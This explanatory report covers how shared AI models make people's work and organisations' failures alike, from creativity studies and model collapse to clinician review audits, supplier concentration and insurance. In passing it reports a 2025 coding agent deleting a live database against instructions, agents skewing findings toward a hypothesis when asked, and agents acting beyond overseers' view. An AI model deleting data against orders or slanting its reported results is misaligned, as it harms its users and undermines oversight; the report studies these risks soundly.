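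*AI-augmented predictions* gives more direct evidence on people who do use AI. In this experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and those who could consult a leading language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. The researchers found no consistent evidence that this help made people's forecasts less varied.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The worry that AI makes people's output more similar has more support in creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

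Doshi and Hauser found that stories were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (such as suitability for publication) when writers could get five ideas from AI than when they had no AI. The least creative writers gained most. But stories by people with access to AI were also more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using AI while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

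Later work found the same pattern more widely. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies and found that people with AI were somewhat more creative (g = 0.27) but produced much less diverse ideas (g = −0.86). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case, a toy-design task in which only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the ideas people had without it.

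How quickly variety falls depends on how many people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, then:

diversity = (1 − x)² × P + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

P is the average difference between two unaided pieces, A is the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and M is the average difference between an unaided piece and an AI-assisted one. Suppose P and M are both 0.6 and A is 0.2.

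| Share of people using the AI | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 |
| 10% | 0.596 |
| 50% | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.200 |

In this example, a trial in which 10% of staff used the AI would show only 1% of the eventual loss of variety. An organisation that wants to know the full effect should therefore measure how similar the AI-assisted pieces are to one another, as well as the change in overall variety.

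Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people who worked with one AI model in different ways. Diversity fell most when people copied the AI's answer, but copying also saved the most effort and improved quality the most. Diversity fell less when people edited the AI's draft or wrote a draft for the AI to finish. More back-and-forth between person and AI, together with a mixture of models and personas, preserved even more diversity.

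### Where the ideas come from

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can use AI without losing variety. Dong and Yakura asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received a metaphor and an explanation from AI, and others thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The table shows how similar a metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

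| | No AI | AI helps explain the person's idea | AI supplies the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

Variety hardly changed when the idea came from the person. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, both groups with AI were more uniform than the group without it. In the Kaggle code study, too, wording converged, but approaches did not clearly converge. Variety of ideas probably matters more than variety of wording for catching mistakes.

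An operator can't easily replace this human variety with role-playing agents. Dong and Yakura gave models personas based on each participant's age, education, first language and other details. When all the personas wrote in English, the most varied of three models reached only about 75% of the diversity of people working without AI. Diversity rose when non-native personas wrote in their first language and then translated, or when the researchers raised the temperature. But coherent output still varied less than the metaphors of people who got their ideas from AI. One model's output varied more at the highest temperature, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

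Personas may still be useful for giving people suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found that varied personas could reduce the loss of diversity among people's stories, although part of the study had limited statistical power.

AI can also reduce shared mistakes on tasks with right answers. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer with or without AI help. Unaided people scored 47.1 on a measure of how similar their errors were, while those who had AI help while working scored 25.7. The people with help also made fewer errors, so they had fewer to share. But their remaining errors were more varied, and a majority vote improved their results more than those of unaided people.

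AI agents that analyse data without people may be less uniform than the studies of creative work suggest. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using a dataset that 73 human teams had already analysed for the same question. In 20 runs each, Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses.

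The person who instructs such agents can still make them fail together. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates hardly changed. A manager who sends the same slanted instruction to many agents is a shared cause of failure, like a faulty register.

### Models that learn from one another's text

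People's choices also affect later models, because developers train them partly on internet text, much of which models now write or help write. If a model tends to leave out a rare fact, a later model that learns mainly from such text is likely to lose that fact. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. It could make people and models more alike over time even if nobody copies an answer directly.

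Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist this decline better than one. They randomly divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text into equal, non-overlapping parts for 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part and then wrote continuations of passages from it. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally among the models, and used them to train the models for the next round.

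They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

At first, one model trained on all the data did best, because each model in the group of 16 had learned from only a sixteenth of it. But the single model quickly got worse when it trained on its own output, while the group of 16 improved. The single model had the best running average for only the first three rounds with one family of models and the first two with another. Over all ten rounds, a group of four had the best average in both families. When Hodel and West used a larger model from the first family, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds, and that was the largest group they tried.

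Replacing 10% of the artificial text with real text in each round helped, especially when there was only one model, but it hardly changed the best number of models. This suggests that a modest supply of new human writing doesn't remove the need for a variety of models.

The experiment doesn't show how many models the world needs. Its models had at most about 350 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current systems. They also began as identical copies and learned from random samples of the same text, but Hodel and West set the effective number of models equal to the actual number, so 16 models counted as 16 wholly distinct ones. A score that accounts for similarity, such as the Vendi score, would probably have been much lower. Dividing the data also means that each model trains on less artificial text in later rounds, which can itself slow the decline, though further tests suggested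 that this alone couldn't explain the result.

Real companies train on much of the same text rather than dividing the internet among themselves, so adding another such company may not provide the benefit seen in the experiment. The experiment also had no people to correct, select or add to what the models wrote.

Some evidence suggests that the decline hasn't started. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) extracted 70 million claims from 27 models' answers to questions about 155 topics. The claims had become substantially more diverse over three years, though larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. The result doesn't show why diversity increased, and developers may have offset some loss by improving their models in other ways.

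### Noticing a failure and taking over

People can also make a system more resilient by noticing a failure, stopping it and taking over the work until someone fixes the problem. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, say that to do this, a human overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for reporting and repairing the problem.

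AI agents make each of these harder to provide. A supervisor may see only a finished report, even though the mistake occurred in a database search many steps earlier. Another company may hold the records of that search. The agent may also act faster than anyone can review its work, or explain a mistake so confidently that the supervisor accepts it. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff lacked the information they needed, whatever authority they had to stop the agents.

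There must also be enough people to take over if the agents stop. Suppose a benefits office uses agents to draft 1,000 letters a day, and ten caseworkers check them. If the agents stop and each caseworker can write 20 letters a day, the office can send only 200. It could still protect the people in greatest need if it had decided beforehand which letters to write first. An office that keeps only enough staff to check the agents' work should therefore expect them to replace only a small part of the agents' output.

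To take over, the caseworkers also have to remember how to write the letters. If they have only approved drafts for two years, they may write more slowly or less accurately, and they may also be worse at noticing bad drafts. This loss of skill could affect every office that uses the system, so one office might not be able to borrow skilled staff from another.

*Tool and Trainer?* tested people who had trained with AI but then worked without it. They found 74.7% of cancers, compared with 70.6% for people who trained without AI but used it while working. Their errors were also slightly less alike than those of people who never had AI. So people can keep a skill they learned with AI after it is taken away, at least for the length of the experiment.

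That result concerns people who were learning, so it isn't evidence that experts keep their skills after years of relying on AI. The studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis don't settle this either, because they mostly measure performance on the task rather than how well people retain skills. An employer could measure skill loss by testing staff without AI before they start using it and every few months afterward, and comparing them with similar staff who continue to work without it. The comparison group is important because performance can also change when cases get harder or experienced colleagues leave.

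### How to test whether human review is independent

Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital compare its clinicians with a model on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians record their diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, the model receives the same information, and the hospital notes who was wrong on each case. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinicians are wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. In total, the clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, roughly half the 15 in the example.

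They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number. This seems too strict. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the pair of one physician and the best model would fail, with a ratio of about 1.4, even though the physician improved the model's results. Showing that a pair meets the limit is also very hard. Even if the errors in the example were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would confirm that the pair meets the limit only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases only 60% of the time.

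A more useful figure is the share of the model's mistakes that the reviewer catches. In the example, the clinicians working alone are right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, or 80%. They could catch that many if they kept their independent judgement, but the hospital also has to measure how many they catch after seeing the model's answer. The second column below gives an invented result.

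| Out of 1,000 cases | Clinician hasn't seen the model's answer | Clinician has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, clinician also wrong | 15 | 45 |
| Model right, clinician wrong | 80 | 20 |
| All mistakes by the clinician | 95 | 65 |
| Share of the model's 75 mistakes caught | 80% | 40% |

Clinicians who see the model's answer make 65 mistakes, fewer than either the clinicians or the model make alone. But they catch only half as many of the model's mistakes as they could. More than two thirds of their remaining mistakes are ones the model also made, and clinicians at other hospitals that use the same model may well repeat them.

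The hospital could obtain both columns during normal work by hiding the model's answer from the clinician on a random sample of cases until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. In the example, hiding it on half of 1,000 cases would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall to 70% would take nearly 8,000 cases, so several hospitals might have to pool their results. Someone who has seen neither diagnosis should decide which one was right, because a judge who relied on the same model would miss the mistakes that matter most.

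The hospital could keep a smaller sample of hidden cases after the trial. If clinicians got steadily worse at these cases, the likely causes would be harder cases or declining skill. If they still did well on the hidden cases but caught fewer of the model's mistakes on ordinary ones, they would have the skill to review its work but would have stopped using that skill.

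## Can these properties be set as requirements?

A hospital can test whether its clinicians still judge independently by hiding its model's answers on a sample of cases. A buyer or regulator, however, has to turn the aim into a requirement that suppliers can't easily evade, since they may want to meet it as cheaply as possible. The simplest requirement is a minimum number of suppliers, but companies that look separate often depend on the same things.

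### Suppliers behind the suppliers

Suppose a company buys a fraud detector, a customer-service agent and a scheduling agent from three vendors. Two of the vendors use the same model, and all three rent servers from the same cloud company. A flaw in that model affects two products, and a cloud outage stops all three. An effective number calculated from the list of vendors would still be three. The vendors may also share training data, software tools and chips. A chip shortage could prevent the other vendors from adding capacity when one fails, though it wouldn't stop a service immediately.

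On 18 November 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, although rival companies run them. Both relied on Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare's post-mortem traced the outage to a configuration file that had grown too big for its software to load. Neither company's model was at fault, and customers who had bought both services to guard against bad answers had no protection against this failure.

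### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

*The AI resilience challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, examines hidden links of this kind. Its main concern, as summarised in the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that seemingly independent systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread through whole industries. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration means that many organisations rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even if every supplier is working normally.

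Both matter to an insurer. As with the ten hospitals that share one model, a shared weakness may not raise the average number of failures, but it can make them happen at once. An insurer that has to pay most of its customers in the same year could go bankrupt. According to Global Reinsurance, Swiss Re Institute has also warned that reliance on a few cloud and AI providers could make losses build up across cyber, liability and business interruption policies.

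The researchers sort risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first zone contains limited losses with clear causes, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover. The second contains losses from identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once, such as a cloud outage. In the third, the error is hard to understand or it is unclear who is liable. In the fourth, nobody can estimate the scale or the causes in advance, and the researchers suggest that governments may have to share the largest losses, as some do for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

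The report also uses insurance as a gauge of whether the risks are still manageable, with higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible warning signs. Insurance is an attractive proxy because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risks, but they learn mostly from past claims, and there have been few large failures involving several AI systems at once. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that several insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions.

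The evidence comes from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study doesn't measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost. The study is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask suppliers than how strict a rule should be.

It recommends tracing dependencies beyond direct suppliers, making someone accountable, limiting what each system may do, and testing whether critical work can continue during a disruption. A test is the easiest of these to put in a contract. For example, a buyer could require a supplier to switch off its main model once a year and be processing at least 80% of normal work within an hour. This sets the minimum acceptable level and the time allowed to reach it, which a single recovery score would not specify.

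Separate tests can still miss a shared weakness. Suppose ten banks use the same main provider and have chosen the same backup, which has room for only three. Each bank passes when it tests the switch on its own. When the main provider fails, all ten switch together and seven have no service. Only a regulator or the backup provider could notice this beforehand.

### What financial authorities want to measure

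The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, suggested ways to monitor these risks in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). For suppliers, the Board considers how critical a service is, how few companies provide it and how easily a bank could replace it. The Board also lists correlated behaviour in markets as a vulnerability, but this is harder to monitor because a survey can establish which model a bank uses but not which loans the model gets wrong.

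The Board can't make binding rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, does require financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to assess how much they depend on each one. The Act addresses concentration, but it doesn't require firms to test whether their models make the same mistakes as other firms' models. No major financial regulator seems to require that yet.

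A regulator could run such a test without access to any bank's model. It could send every bank the same 1,000 invented loan applications, including some that any competent lender should accept, and count how many of those acceptable applications every bank rejects. This would measure the co-failure rate across a market instead of a pool of models. The applications would have to stay secret and change each year, or the banks would learn to pass the test.

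### A worked requirement for software

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out a requirement for software that AI models write, defend and attack. The model that checks the code must differ from the one that wrote it, and someone must measure how often the two fail together, then measure it again whenever either side changes its model, vendor or fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job).

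Ghanem starts with IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, which requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Companies can meet this requirement and still not provide an independent check. Suppose a bank hires one firm to write its payment software and another to check it. The firms have different staff, managers and budgets, so they meet the standard. But both have licensed the same model, one to write the code and the other to review it. When reviewing the code, the model is likely to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes when writing it.

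Requiring a different vendor would help only partly. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same errors. The framework therefore lists the different things two models might share.

| What the models share | What can go wrong in both | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same bad habits or the same planted falsehoods | Ask vendors how far their data overlap |
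| Base model | The same malicious input fools both | Measure joint failures |
| Training method or vendor | A checker favours work that resembles its own | Hide who wrote the code |
| Tools and instructions | One misleading document or wrong setting affects both | Audit the configuration |

To measure joint failure, Ghanem compares how often the checker misses two kinds of flaw:

ratio = (share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses) ÷ (share of independently planted flaws that it misses)

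A ratio of 1 means the checker is no worse at finding the builder's flaws than anyone else's. Suppose the builder puts a flaw in 100 of 1,000 programs. If the checker misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the builder's, the ratio is 3, and 30 flawed programs get through instead of 10.

A contract that specified only this ratio would reward the wrong checker. A checker that misses 12% of the builder's flaws and 4% of planted ones has a ratio of 3. Another that misses half of both has a perfect ratio of 1, but lets through about four times as many of the builder's flaws. A supplier could also improve its ratio by getting worse at finding planted flaws. The contract should therefore also limit the share of the builder's flaws that the checker misses.

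The planted flaws must also be about as hard to find as the builder's. If they are easier, the ratio will be above 1 even when the two models have nothing in common. Testing several unrelated checkers on both sets would help detect this, because a high ratio for all of them would suggest that the builder's flaws are harder to find.

Repeated measurement takes a lot of work. Suppose a checker misses 15% of the builder's flaws and 10% of planted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester needs nearly 700 flaws of each kind. If one program in ten contains a flaw, the builder has to write about 7,000 programs to produce that many, and someone other than the checker has to find the flaws in them. Ghanem wants a separate ratio for each type of flaw, since two models may fail independently on memory errors but together on errors about who may log in. A company whose vendors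 update their models every month could hardly repeat these measurements for every product, so they make most sense where a missed flaw would do serious harm.

Checking tools that aren't AI models are often a cheaper way to get independent checks. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes, and it doesn't rely on the patterns of normal code that a language model has learned. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which allowed no human help, the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. But a fuzzer finds only bugs that cause crashes, and no tool can check whether the specification describes the right behavior. Ghanem leaves that decision to people, who also answer for the results and can stop the system.

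The framework also limits what an agent may do without approval, with the ability to undo an action as the most important criterion. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions prohibited any changes. A saved copy made recovery possible, and the vendor then separated test data from live data and improved its tools for reversing changes. A buyer can test whether undo works in an afternoon, but measuring joint failure may take months.

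Ghanem reports no new experiments. Earlier studies support the claim that pairs of similar models fail together, but nobody has tested whether the builder, the defender and the attacker all miss the same flaws.

### Building the aim into training

Ghanem's requirement applies to models that already exist. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with one set of training data can produce several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. If three banks each used one of these models, a good loan applicant who applied to all three would rarely be rejected by every one.

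Sometimes all the models fail because the data include nobody like that applicant. Suppose one applicant in 100 has an unusual but reliable kind of income. A random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of including nobody with that kind of income. With 200 records the chance falls to 13%, and with 300 to 5%. If such people are missing, every model may learn to reject them, however many the developer trains. The paper proves that no training method can avoid this problem in general, and concludes that running several models gives "false security" unless independent data support them.

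In other cases, the data are adequate but a model fails because of random choices made during training, such as its starting values. Training again with new random choices can then help. The paper proves this for replicable procedures, which nearly always give the same verdict on a person when the training sample changes but the random choices stay the same. Suppose a procedure is wrong about an applicant 10% of the time, and a new sample changes its verdict at most 1% of the time. Then, for at least 90% of samples, the chance that three models trained on the same data with different random choices are all wrong is at most 2.7%. But replicable procedures can need thousands of times as much data, so according to the paper, it is more efficient to train each model on its own data unless there is another reason to want replicability.

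With three separate full-size datasets, the chance that all three models are wrong about this applicant falls from 10% to 0.1%. If the developer can't get more data, it can split what it has and accept weaker models. When some available rule fits the data perfectly, two models trained on separate halves have a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

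But splitting doesn't help people who are missing from the data. If three banks divide 300 records equally, the chance that none of them has an example of the unusual income stays at 5%, but the chance that a given bank lacks one rises from 5% to 37%. A regulator who wanted to protect such applicants would do better to require lenders to collect more records about them. The proofs cover only models that give yes-or-no answers, and the paper leaves models that generate text to future work.

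### Changing the market instead of the models

A regulator could also change the conditions in which the models act instead of changing the models themselves. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each had to send one load a day for 30 days. The agents chose among 20 carriers (trucking companies) that differed in price, customer ratings, capacity and specialty. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first with enough space. Carriers that turned work away raised their prices the next day.

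In the basic set-up, where every agent ran on a GPT model and could see all 20 carriers, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents picked the same carrier on the first day. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. By the last five days, the top three's share of recent first choices had fallen to about 46%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. The favourite filled up, so agents had to use other carriers, including new ones with no ratings. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended with a similar share. Limited capacity was therefore the main reason choices spread out, and prices mainly affected how quickly they did. Spreading out also cost the shippers more, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96.

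Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lowered the top three carriers' final share only to 41%, a drop that could have been chance. All three models tended to favour the same carrier on the first day, so mixing them added little variety. Telling agents how much space each carrier had left cut the share to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' average gain, mainly because fewer loads went undelivered.

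The result for mixed models comes from only five runs, so mixing could still have a moderate benefit. All the agents had the same instructions apart from their priorities, whereas real companies would write their own. The choice of model did matter. When every agent ran on Claude, the top three's share stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers the agents could see, while with Gemini it reached 51% when they could see all 20. In this market, switching every agent to Claude would have lowered that share more than requiring several vendors.

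Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a duty to disclose capacity could be a lighter alternative to regulating models. Disclosure would help the ten banks with one backup provider, because each could see that the provider had too little capacity and choose another. It wouldn't help with shared mistakes. When every hospital's model makes the same wrong diagnosis, nothing forces the models to try a second choice in the way a full truck forces an agent to.

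### What the requirements would cost

A company has good reason to pay for its own backup, because it loses money when its service stops. It has much less reason to pay to be different from its competitors, since most of the benefit goes to other people, such as an applicant whom every other firm has rejected. Buyers can therefore require redundancy and recovery without a regulator, but diversity across a market will probably need one.

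Such a rule could require some companies to use a worse model. Suppose the best model decides 90% of benefit claims correctly and the next best 80%. If no model may handle more than half of the claims, average accuracy falls to 85%, adding 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Those extra errors may be acceptable if the rule prevents a fault that would affect everybody at once, but they are harder to justify if a tested fallback would give similar protection.

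Equally accurate models can still decide identical claims differently. If two models are each right on 90% of claims and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18%. An office that assigns claims to the two at random will give different answers to two people with identical circumstances about 9% of the time, which would be hard to defend in an appeal. The office could instead send every claim to both models and have a caseworker settle the disagreements. For every 1,000 claims, both models would give the same wrong answer on only about 10, but the office would pay for twice the computing and for caseworkers to decide about 180 claims.

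Using more providers can also weaken security, because each one holds confidential data and gives attackers another way in. If each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others, an office with five providers has a 4.9% chance of at least one. Diversity also has a security benefit. If models share training data or a base model, an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it against all of them, and using different models makes that harder. For a service that must keep running, five providers may be safer than one, because four can carry on if one fails. But if all five hold the same medical records, a single breach is enough to expose them, so the office should send each provider only the records it needs.
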